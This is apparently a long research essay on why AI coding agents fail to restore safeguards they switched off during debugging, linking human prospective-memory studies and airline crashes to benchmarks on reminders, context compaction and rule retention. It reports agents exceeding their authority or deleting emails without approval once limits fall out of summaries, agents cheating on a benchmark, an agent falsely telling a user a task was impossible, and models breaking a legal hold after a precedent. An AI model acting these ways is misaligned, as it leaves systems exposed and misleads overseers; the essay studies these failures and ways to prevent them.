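The top row of the table shows that an interruption does about as much damage just before a middle step as just before the last one. But even without an interruption, people forgot the last step, the cleaning, about fourteen times as often as they did another step out of order. Most of them knew the procedure. Of the 31 people in the analysis, 20 forgot the cleaning at least once, but the researchers had already excluded two others who forgot it every time and may never have learned it.

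In a second experiment, the machine needed cleaning in only a third of the trials. At the start of those trials, participants had to click to acknowledge a message asking them to clean it after the order. They still forgot in about 27% of those trials, compared with 16% of trials in the first experiment. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is not exact. But the second is the better match for a relaxed constraint, because the need to restore a constraint arises partway through a particular job and falls due at the end, and the person has had little or no practice at that combination of steps.

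### What helps

The most effective remedies give a cue when the action is due or move the action so that it comes before the goal is reached. Li and colleagues describe two experiments that tested these remedies with the tracker game. Chung and Byrne compared a cue that appeared just before the player had to switch off the tracker with a static cue that appeared earlier. The late cue eliminated the error, while the early one made no reliable difference. This fits Altmann and Trafton's model, in which an early reminder has time to fade.

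Byrne and Davis tried to motivate players by praising good performance, reporting poor performance and retraining them. Errors fell over the sessions in every group, but none of these measures reduced errors more than practice alone. They also redesigned the game so that players had to deal with the tracker before they could complete the task, and nobody forgot the tracker in that version. Cash machines that return the card before releasing the cash use the same solution.

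When a task can't be redesigned, a person can prepare a cue in advance. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's if-then plans tie an action to a specific situation. For example, a programmer decides, "If I detach the debugger, I will close the port." Making the plan brings the cue and the action to mind together, which is how a link forms in Altmann and Trafton's model. The stronger results with associated cues are another reason to expect such plans to help. A plan to close the port "when I'm done" would be weaker, because people forget the step once they are done.

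Altmann and Trafton make a similar suggestion for interruptions. A warning often comes a few seconds before the interruption, as when a phone rings before anyone answers it. People could use that time to find something in their surroundings that will still be there when they return, and connect it with what they have to do next. Wilson and colleagues offer simpler advice, which is to keep the delay short. In the payment case, that would mean closing the port as soon as the debugging ends instead of leaving it for a final cleanup.

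### Checklists and two crashes

A checklist lets people rely less on memory, since they only have to read the next item. Pilots use checklists constantly and still leave steps out. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, Dismukes looked at the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which investigators found crew error to be a cause. In five of them, accidentally omitting a normal step played a pivotal role. This count covers only omissions that contributed to accidents, so it can't show how many omissions checklists prevented.

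Dismukes's *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* describes the pressure on the crew of Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 waiting in a long queue to take off from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988. The crew shut down one engine to save fuel. When the aircraft was fourth in line, they restarted it and began their checklists. The controller then unexpectedly told them to go past the other aircraft to the runway, and 30 seconds later cleared them for take-off. They rushed to finish, and the aircraft started its take-off with its wing flaps, which provide extra lift at low speed, still retracted. It crashed just after leaving the ground, and 14 people died.

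Unlike the crew of Flight 1141, who left out a step of their own, the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 failed to notice a step that someone else had left out. Before the flight, which crashed in Greece in 2005, engineers on the ground had switched the cabin's pressurisation from automatic to manual to test for leaks, and the selector was still on manual at take-off. The cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed, the pilots lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died. The pilots could have noticed the selector during several checks before and after take-off, but they missed it each time. They had not made the change themselves, so they had never formed an intention to switch it back. An AI agent is in the same position when it inherits a system with a safeguard already off.

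## Whether language models forget in the same way

Like the people in these experiments, language models can answer a question about something they were told earlier and still fail to act on it when nobody asks. Zhang and colleagues built TriggerBench to measure this gap.

### A remark, a delay and a trigger

TriggerBench has 1,265 tasks drawn from 488 scenarios. In each scenario, a user mentions something in passing, the conversation moves on, and the user later says something that makes the remark relevant. In one, a cello is too big for the back seat of a taxi, so it goes in the boot. Half an hour later, the user is about to get out, and the model should mention the cello without being asked.

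| Group | Scenarios | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 108 | The user is about to leave something behind or expose something private |
| Timing | 143 | The user is about to miss a commitment |
| Rules | 133 | The user is about to break a rule they set for themselves |
| Interrupted tasks | 56 | The user has not returned to work they put aside |
| Safe coding | 48 | A debugging shortcut or disabled check is about to go live |

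Each scenario comes in a clean version and a version whose last message also contains an unrelated request. The state-tracking, rules and coding scenarios also have a version that needs no reminder, for example because the taxi driver has already mentioned the cello.

The coding group is the closest to the payment case. In one scenario, a developer comments out the check that lets only administrators delete users, to trace a fault. Three hours later, the developer says the feature is ready and asks the assistant to push it to production. The assistant should point out that the check is still off. Its general instructions already include raising anything that looks likely to cause a problem, so it does not have to guess whether warnings are welcome.

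Zhang and colleagues kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 could solve it from just the remark and the trigger but could not guess the reminder from the trigger alone. GPT-4o judged the replies and, on a sample of 104, agreed with each of two human annotators about 94% of the time.

### Answering and acting

Zhang and colleagues wrote their direct questions about the remark, such as where the user had left a laptop charger, for the 440 scenarios outside the coding group. They then lengthened the conversations with unrelated dialogue, up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 75,000 English words.

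GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. But over the same range, the share of scenarios in which it gave the reminder unprompted fell from above 90% to below 40%. The share for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it replies, fell from 96% to 44%.

So the model had not lost the information. It could also connect the remark to the trigger, because it usually gave the reminder when little text separated the two. The longer conversation lacked a good cue. A question about the charger directs the model to the right sentence among thousands by naming the charger, while a user who says they are heading home doesn't mention it. Einstein and McDaniel's volunteers showed a similar gap between recalling words on request and pressing a key unprompted.

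Much of the decline happens well before 100,000 tokens. The figure above 90% must come from the shortest version, which contains little more than the remark and the trigger, because GPT-4o gave the reminder in only 62.91% of clean tasks at the ordinary length. Ordinary-length conversations average about 2,500 tokens, which an agent can get through in a few commands.

### What a clearer cue changes

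The rules group can be used to test the cue explanation because its requests usually share words with the earlier rule. For example, a user resolves not to spend more than 50 dollars on a takeaway and later asks for an 85-dollar sushi platter. Such overlap occurs in 95% of the rules scenarios, but in at most 6% of those in the state-tracking, timing and interrupted-task groups. GPT-4o still gave the reminder in about 90% of rules scenarios at 100,000 tokens.

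Shared words may not be the whole reason. "I must not" also expresses an obligation more plainly than a remark about where a cello is. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of plainness separately by adding a request for a heads-up to the original remark, without hinting at when it would be needed. These are GPT-4.1's scores on clean tasks:

| Group and length | Passing remark | Explicit request |
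|---|---|---|
| State tracking, ordinary | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| State tracking, 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Timing, ordinary | 58.7% | 81.1% |
| Timing, 40,000 tokens | 25.9% | 58.0% |

The gains suggest that many failures occur because the model never treats the remark as creating a duty. But even with an explicit request, GPT-4.1 scored about 19 points lower on state tracking and 23 points lower on timing in the longer conversation. Those drops look more like failures to recall a known duty at the right moment than failures to recognize it.

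In the payment case, an agent might write at step 18 that it is disabling signature verification to replay some events. This is only a passing remark unless the agent adds that it must turn verification back on before finishing. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explicit version works better, though they tested requests from users, not an agent's notes to itself. They also found that models gave more reminders later if they had written their own reply to the user's remark than if the reply was scripted. This is mildly encouraging for agents, which write their own commands and comments.

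Searching the earlier conversation for passages similar to the latest message does not replace a cue, because the search also depends on the latest message resembling the earlier remark. In the timing scenarios, a standard search tool found the relevant remark 56.6% of the time, but only 15.4% of the time when the last message also contained an unrelated request. Another system, which picked out important facts as they came up and kept them permanently in the prompt, had the remark available 95.1% of the time, and 90.2% with the unrelated request. Using GPT-4.1, this system gave more reminders than GPT-4.1 did with the full conversation, but also more unnecessary ones, so the overall score was only 62.29%, compared with 60.00% for the full conversation.

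### Competing requests and hard mathematics

An unrelated request in the last message made every model below less likely to give the reminder.

| Model | Clean | With a competing request | Correctly gave no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.91% | 22.34% | 82.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.83% | 64.14% | 62.63% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.75% | 64.55% | 42.90% |
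| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.16% | 91.60% | 43.94% |

The trigger's wording stayed the same, so the added request caused the drop. GPT-4.1's score halved, while GPT-5.2 lost only about seven points at high reasoning effort but 25 without reasoning. This suggests that working through the message before replying protects against this kind of distraction. An agent at step 60 of the payment run faces a similar competing demand, because the tests have passed and the user is waiting for a report.

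Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of demanding intervening work by having Qwen3-235B-Thinking solve a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before the trigger. They combined 100 scenarios with 30 problems and left the model's reasoning in the conversation. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took about 50,000.

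More reasoning also means more text between the remark and the trigger, so this decline could be another effect of length. Zhang and colleagues argue that difficulty matters too. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder in 47.1% of those where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of those where it had not. They conclude that failed attempts leave less "spare" reasoning capacity. The evidence for this is weak, because with 272 and 143 runs the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors. That figure treats every run as independent, although the runs reuse the same scenarios and problems.

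The type of scenario made a much bigger difference. After the mathematics, the model gave the reminder in 98.7% of runs with rules scenarios but only 26.3% with timing scenarios. Hard intervening work did little harm when the trigger was a strong cue.

### Disabled checks in the coding group

GPT-4.1's results for the coding group follow from subtracting its scores in the other four groups from its totals.

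| GPT-4.1 on 48 coding scenarios | Ordinary length | About 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Warned that the safeguard was off | 30 | 18 |
| Warned despite a competing request | 3 | 1 |
| Gave no warning when the developer had already restored it | 29 | 27 |

At the ordinary length, the model missed 18 of the 48 disabled safeguards in the clean version and 45 when the developer also asked something else, such as how to release the new version gradually. Its success rate of about 6% with a competing request was the lowest of the five groups. The longer conversations contain real logs from coding agents, so they reasonably imitate what an agent has in its context window after a long run.

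The last row of the table also shows that GPT-4.1 did not distinguish very well between a safeguard that still had to be restored and one that someone had already restored. At the ordinary length, it warned about the safeguard in 30 scenarios where it was off and in 19 where the developer had said it was back on.

Newer and stronger models did better. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed only nine of the 488 clean tasks across all groups, so it caught at least 39 of the 48 disabled safeguards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking gave the warning in 66.3% of coding runs after the mathematics problems, though those runs used only 20 of the scenarios.

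### Unnecessary reminders

GPT-5.2 scored high, but it also gave many unnecessary reminders. At high effort, it was right in only 43.94% of the cases that needed no reminder. In the rest, it warned the user about something they had already dealt with or were not about to do.

Zhang and colleagues report that models that remind more often also give more false alarms. This holds between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but extra reasoning did not worsen the trade-off within GPT-5.2. Going from no reasoning to high effort added about eight points on clean tasks and 27 on tasks with a competing request, while the score on cases needing no reminder barely changed.

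Instructions, by contrast, mostly reduced either missed reminders or false alarms at the expense of the other. On a subset of 260 tasks, telling GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance raised its score on clean tasks from 60% to 88%, but lowered its score on cases needing no reminder from 88.3% to 53.3%. Telling GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty had the opposite effect, cutting its score on tasks with a competing request from 92% to 57%.

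False alarms matter less for an agent than for a conversational assistant, provided the agent responds by checking. An agent that wrongly suspects the debugging port is still open can check with one command, but if it changes the firewall without checking, it may undo a correct setting.

### Duties at the end and prohibitions throughout

The findings of two studies from spring 2026 seem to conflict on which instructions models forget. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models most often failed to follow instructions to do something at the end of a response, and almost always obeyed prohibitions. A month later, Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that models began to violate prohibitions as a conversation went on but kept following instructions to do something.

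Mittal gave three models a writing task with one formatting rule and added a second task, such as a trivia question or an arithmetic problem. Simple programs checked whether the response followed the rule. Across models and tasks, the second task lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points. With an arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points each for o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. For rules against commas or particular words, compliance fell by no more than 11 points for any model.

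Each rule had only six examples, so a single example accounts for 17 points. Some of the failures are also disputable. Mittal identifies 44 in which the model wrote the required ending but then kept writing. In one, the model was told to write a rap that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and also a news summary. It ended the rap correctly and wrote the summary below it. That broke the rule as the checker applied it, but the model had not forgotten the phrase. The models also followed some rules about endings reliably. In a further experiment with several rules at once, DeepSeek included a required postscript every time and Llama 98.6% of the time.

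Gamage's experiment ran for longer. A model investigating a simulated server fault read a policy file with eight formatting rules at turn 2. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a full incident report, which a program checked against the rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models but recorded results for each rule for only four of the models. One, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. The table shows results for the other three without added tool descriptions. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

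| Rule, compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73%, 20% | 77%, 63% | 60%, 10% |
| Never use code blocks | 100%, 53% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% |
| Include the incident number | 100%, 100% | 37%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100%, 100% | 43%, 87% | 47%, 33% |

This evidence supports a general law about prohibitions less strongly than Gamage's title implies. The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decay, and the ban on code blocks for most of the rest. Bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87% of trials at turn 25. The audit marker, an end-of-response duty, was unreliable in both Nemotron and Qwen, so the two studies partly agree on that point.

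The remaining disagreement probably comes from how the experiments were designed. Mittal's models had one rule in a short prompt, whereas Gamage's had eight in a file they had read many turns earlier. Gamage's positive duties also applied to every response, so each time the model included the incident number, it added another example for later responses to copy. A ban on bullet points produces such an example only when the model breaks it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this self-reinforcement from the effect of a longer context.

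Restoring a constraint is a positive duty, but the agent performs it only once, at the end. It has no earlier restorations of the same port to copy, so the durability of Gamage's repeated duties gives little reason to expect that it will remember this one. Mittal's closing phrase is a better analogue, although writing a phrase is much easier than finding and reversing a configuration change. Gamage's result is more relevant to the period before restoration. If the company allows the open port only for debugging and forbids the agent to use it for anything else, the agent may become less likely to follow that prohibition over a long run.

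Both studies recommend repeating instructions, but neither shows that this is enough. In Mittal's main comparison, a prominent rule and a closing reminder raised compliance to between 90% and 100%, but those prompts also dropped the original writing task, so the model had less to do. When Mittal compared otherwise identical prompts containing several rules, with and without the closing reminder, the reminder added an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Gamage advises restating prohibitions every few turns but did not test this.

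### Newer models and standing rules

The gap between recall and action also appears in models released since GPT-5.2, though it is often small. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rule at the start of a conversation and tested whether they still followed it up to 12 turns later. The models failed to follow the rule in 79 of 875 tests. In 70 of those, the model could still restate the rule in a copy of the same conversation.

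Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. Models could restate the rule in 27 of the other 32, so the pattern does not depend on one weak model. Zhu and Yuan also report which kinds of rules failed most, but that breakdown is unreliable because two of their tables are inconsistent with each other.

A model that breaks a rule it can restate did not necessarily lack a cue to follow it. In the longest conversations of a follow-up, which ran 50 turns, six models recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the response. A model that writes 43 words when it knows it must write exactly 40 has failed to carry out an instruction it remembers. Similarly, an agent that can name the port it opened may have tried to close it and failed.

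Zhu and Yuan's rules were explicit and always in force, so they are easier to follow than a duty mentioned in passing that falls due later. Delayed duties remain difficult. In Liu and Gabriel's simulated week of errands, the best set-up, a GPT-5.4 agent, scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary actions.

None of these studies measures whether an agent restores a safeguard it relaxed itself. TriggerBench tests whether a model warns a user about something the user said, and the model has no tools to inspect or repair the setting. An agent may do better because it made the change and can look at the configuration, or worse because nobody sends it a message about going to production and its only trigger is that its work seems finished. The studies also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so their failure rates are not estimates for current agents.

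### Where the human parallel fails

Language models resemble people most in how they respond to cues. Both do better when the moment for action clearly resembles the original intention, and both can do worse under competing demands. These similarities are good reasons to borrow human remedies such as if-then plans and late reminders, but they do not show that the underlying processes are the same.

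In Altmann and Trafton's model, a goal loses activation over time unless the person rehearses it. Text in a context window does not fade with time. If a user leaves the payment run open overnight and resumes it in the morning, the agent's note from step 18 is unchanged. The text that accumulates after the note weakens its influence. Mittal and Gamage both suggest that later material competes with an earlier instruction for the model's attention, but they measured only the models' responses, not what happened inside the models.

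People can also remember something after they have stopped working, as when someone halfway home realises that they left a door unlocked. An agent in the basic loop cannot do this, because its final message ends the run.

The other difference works in the agent's favour, because a program can search an agent's context but not a person's memory. As long as the original text is still there, the program can find every command that changed a setting. The harness can then supply the missing cue by showing the model those commands before it finishes.

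## How compaction loses the obligation and keeps the relaxed setting

Compaction removes the commands that relaxed a constraint but leaves the settings they changed in place. A harness can then no longer find those commands by searching the agent's context, and the agent may carry on with safeguards off and no record that it meant to turn them back on.

### The payment run after step 40

Suppose the harness compacts the conversation at step 40 of the payment run, when the agent has relaxed all four constraints. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that the agent then continues from the summary as if it were the full history. The configuration file still switches signature verification off, the build file still skips the type-check, and the cloud account still lists the open port. The database session stays relaxed for as long as its connection is open. Only the context window recorded that the agent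 made these changes, why it made them, what the earlier values were, and that it intended to reverse them, so the agent loses any of these facts that the summary omits.

Some harnesses reload part of the lost material after compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. That could return the configuration file to the agent's context, with verification still switched off. But if neither the file nor the summary marks the change as temporary, the agent may assume the company chose it, as a second agent inheriting the system might. Claude Code would not reload the firewall rule, because it isn't a file.

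Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much of an agent's progress survives outside the conversation. They used 96 software repairs that an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had completed in three attempts out of three. They interrupted a successful run partway, then had the agent continue under different conditions, with no more steps than the original run had left. These are the results for runs interrupted three-quarters of the way through:

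| What the agent had | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| The original files, no history | 15.6% |
| The partly repaired files, no history | 71.9% |
| The partly repaired files and a summary | 86.1% |

The files alone preserved most of the progress. Chen and colleagues conclude that a summary in such tasks mainly needs to include what the files can't show, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps. An obligation to restore a constraint is one such next step.

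### A decision that existed only in the agent's reasoning

Most studies of compaction test whether a user's instructions survive. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) instead follows a decision an agent made itself, so its case is the closest to a restoration obligation. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, was looking for a way to clean up text copied from a terminal, and decided in its reasoning to intercept the harness's own copy function. The harness compacted the conversation before the agent had written any code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and told the user that intercepting the copy function was impossible.

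Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the default summary from Pi, the harness, it did so in 13 of 35. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the same session, it kept to the plan in none of 20 runs, and every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to do it. Pi's default summariser does not receive the agent's reasoning, so it could not have copied the decision from it.

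The paper's own method keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, along with a short trace of each tool call. The agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with this method. Even with a version that could not retrieve the reasoning, it did so in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for Pi's default and another add-on combined. The agent could apparently work out some of its intention from its earlier messages and tool calls.

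The researchers selected this one case because the agent had lost its plan, so the figures are not general failure rates. They do suggest an easy precaution, which is for the agent to say in a visible message that it intends to turn signature verification back on. If that intention appears only in its reasoning, the agent may lose it at the first compaction, whereas the summariser can copy a visible message.

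### Rules that disappear while the work continues

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) compared five compaction methods in a single harness, OpenCode. They measured what agents lost and whether the loss lowered their scores. In the default method, the model doing the task summarises its own conversation. Of the other four, one also clears old tool outputs, one saves the full conversation to a file, one strips out older reasoning before summarising, and one has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

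The agents worked on three long benchmarks. In PaperBench they reproduce published research, in ProgramBench they rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation, and in PostTrainBench they train a small language model.

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear in the user's first message, which the summary replaces. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. The summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

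| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out cannot return. The changing mix of models may also account for part of the rise. GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost the most rules, compacted about 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.6, so it wrote more of the late summaries.

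An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that compaction drops. Lost rules also can't explain why agents began cheating on ProgramBench, because those agents started before their first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people had given Claude Code 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They dropped only 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Turning signature verification back on is more like these two kinds of instruction than like a specification, because it adds nothing to the repair the company asked for.

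### Why task scores hardly changed

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. No other method beat the default on any benchmark, and some lowered scores. Stripping out reasoning, for example, cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43.

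Salle and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks having a fixed goal and leaving the agent's progress on disk, so the agent can resume work after compaction by reading its own files. Losing the rules doesn't lower the score because the agent can finish the program without them, though not properly. On ProgramBench, where nearly all the progress is in files, even GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same at every threshold.

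The other two models' larger context windows probably didn't protect them, since all the models compacted at the same token counts. Newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more practice in training at continuing from one. The experiment was also small, with a few tasks per benchmark and two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest losses.

A team that chooses a compaction method by task success would also fail to notice lost obligations. In the payment run, a summary could omit all four obligations and the company's tests would still pass.

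### Why the measured losses differ so much

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of user constraints survived compaction on average. In their test suite, CONPACT (called COMPINT in earlier work), they inserted one instruction at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens. The instruction had little to do with the surrounding text, and the conversation was often stitched together from many shorter ones. They compacted the conversations mostly with open-weight models. Retention was much higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one of the three settings.

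In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compressed 20 real agent configuration files rather than conversations. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve the text and keep every safety rule word for word. It kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. These files consist largely of rules, procedures and facts about a project, so a summariser has little padding to remove first. In a coding session, it can discard thousands of tokens of old command output before it has to cut an instruction.

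*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) reports the steepest loss. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file. The file then disappeared, and the agent went on to audit unrelated code. The facts were absent from 106 of 108 summaries.

| Study | What had to survive | How much survived |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | Users' constraints in real coding sessions | 81% in the next summary |
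| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three rules in the first message | 69% in the first summary, 36% in the tenth |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in configuration files | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
| Wang and colleagues | One inserted instruction in a long conversation | 17% |
| Saha | Ten facts unrelated to the work | None in 106 of 108 summaries |

Information is most likely to survive compaction when it bears on what the agent is building, when a strong model writes the summary, and when the harness compacts only once. The table gives no survival rate for an obligation to restore a constraint, which could survive more or less often than a user's rule. The obligation concerns files the agent has just edited, which helps, but the agent may have mentioned it only once and can continue the repair without it.

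Asking the summariser to preserve constraints doesn't solve the problem. The prompts used by Salle and colleagues and by Zerhoudi and colleagues already asked for this. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at constraints, which improved retention, but it stayed below 40% in the chat conversations.

### What happens when a summary omits a limit

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such omissions change what agents do. Five models carried out simulated operations, such as preparing to roll back a live service, under limits on what they could do without approval. The models exceeded their authority in none of 100 runs when they had the full conversation, and in none of the runs when they had a summary that kept the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, they exceeded their authority in 87% of runs.

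The researchers deliberately left the limits out and chose four kinds of task in which violations were common. Across a wider set of ten, the figure was 62%. The experiment therefore shows how much an omission can matter, but not how often one occurs. Shortening the context did no harm as long as the limits stayed in.

When a summary omits a restoration obligation, the consequences are more certain than when it omits a limit. In another of Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents that had lost their limits did no damage when no forbidden action was available to them. But an agent that has lost its obligation to close a port will leave it open just by finishing the repair and writing its report.

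### Pinning text so that compaction cannot remove it

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in view. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. That rate fell back to zero when the rule was pinned, meaning that the harness copied it unchanged into the context after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens.

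Chen also tested the same policies in different messages. Compaction caused no extra violations when a policy was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the harness preserved. When the policy was in an ordinary user message, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

Zerhoudi and colleagues automated the choice of what to pin. Their software classifies each line of an agent's instructions and keeps safety rules and procedures word for word. It preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds of compression. But pinned text takes up space, and the software preserved just 80% of the rules when the whole file had to shrink to a tenth of its length.

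The classifier can also miss a rule that is phrased as a plain statement. One model recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased like "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A classifier that checked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised the 62% to 90%.

Pinning keeps the text in the agent's context, but models can still fail to act on it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still did so in 13.

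### Why a duty created during the task is harder to pin

The location of the first prompt is known before the run begins, so a harness can copy the prompt directly. Chen and colleagues copied the task instruction this way in *CompAct-Bench*, and Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must outlast compaction in the project's main instruction file. Such a rule usually applies until the end of the run, so nobody has to decide when to remove it.

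The obligation to turn signature verification back on doesn't exist until step 18, so to pin it, the harness has to find it among the agent's commands and messages. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints into a list and append the list to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints, but it would miss this obligation because the model reads only the user's messages. Having it read the agent's output too would mean processing far more text. The agent might also write only that verification is off for the replay, and classifiers most often miss plain statements like that. If the agent never recognised the obligation, the harness would have no sentence to pin, only the command that turned verification off.

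The pinned text also has to include the earlier setting, and it has to expire once the agent restores that setting. The agent could undo a correct setting if the reminder remains after that, and the port stays open if the reminder expires too early.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) describes a system that manages how obligations expire. The system gives each open obligation an identifier and carries the obligation through compaction. To retire an obligation, a model has to cite the logged steps that show the agent carried it out, and the system still marks it as claimed but unverified.

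For settings in files, the agent can more simply write a comment beside the line it changes, giving the original value and saying that the change is temporary. The comment survives compaction along with the setting, but the agent will see it only if it reads the file again before finishing. If the harness automatically supplies a record kept outside the context, the agent doesn't have to reread the file. When Saha's software supplied the ten facts this way, they reached the agent after all 138 compactions.

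## When the cause is something other than forgetting

An agent can keep track of everything it did and still leave a safeguard off. In the payment case, the agent may have regarded disabling the type-check as part of the repair from the start. It may have counted the job as done once the company's tests passed. Or it may have tried the type-check again, seen the build fail and left it off. A reader can't tell any of these cases from forgetting by looking at the build file alone.

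### Changes the agent never saw as temporary

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, traced leftover code back to the steps that produced it. They took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and split each final change into blocks that they could undo separately. If the task's tests still passed without a block, they counted it as unneeded. They used simple rules and a model to label the step that wrote each unneeded block as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.

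On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to Python projects, agents left 3,987 unneeded blocks of code. Of these, 83% came from steps in which the agents wrote the fix, and only 154 (about 4%) came from debugging steps. Scratch scripts and debugging print statements almost never remained at the end.

This suggests that agents usually remove what they regard as scratch work and leave what they regard as part of the solution. If the payment agent regarded its edit at step 25 as part of the solution, it had nothing to restore. The evidence is indirect, though. The count covers only program code, so it excludes firewall rules, database sessions and build settings. The method also attributes each block to the last step that changed it, so a debugging hack that the agent later revised counts as part of the fix.

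### How one exception leads to another

An agent may also recognise a rule, make a legitimate exception to it and then wrongly extend that exception to later cases. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one graphics card. Each model worked through a queue of ten items, such as files to delete, and could act on an item, skip it or ask the user. The seventh item was off limits, such as a file under a legal hold. The queue had two versions that differed only in the third item, which was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold the legal department had lifted, so that deleting it was correct.

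| Model | Runs without a violation, after an ordinary item | Runs without a violation, after a correct exception |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The rate fell in all 13 models, although in two, including Seed-OSS-36B, the drop could be due to chance. Each figure comes from the sampling settings that produced the largest effect for that model.

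To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the models' histories. When they replaced the deletion of the third file with a skip, models became more likely to skip the seventh. The same replacement at an ordinary file changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested. This is not a practical remedy, because the label gives the model the answer, but it shows that the models were copying their earlier decision instead of checking the current item's status. Most models that had to give a one-word verdict before acting wrote that the forbidden item was allowed, so they were not knowingly breaking the rule.

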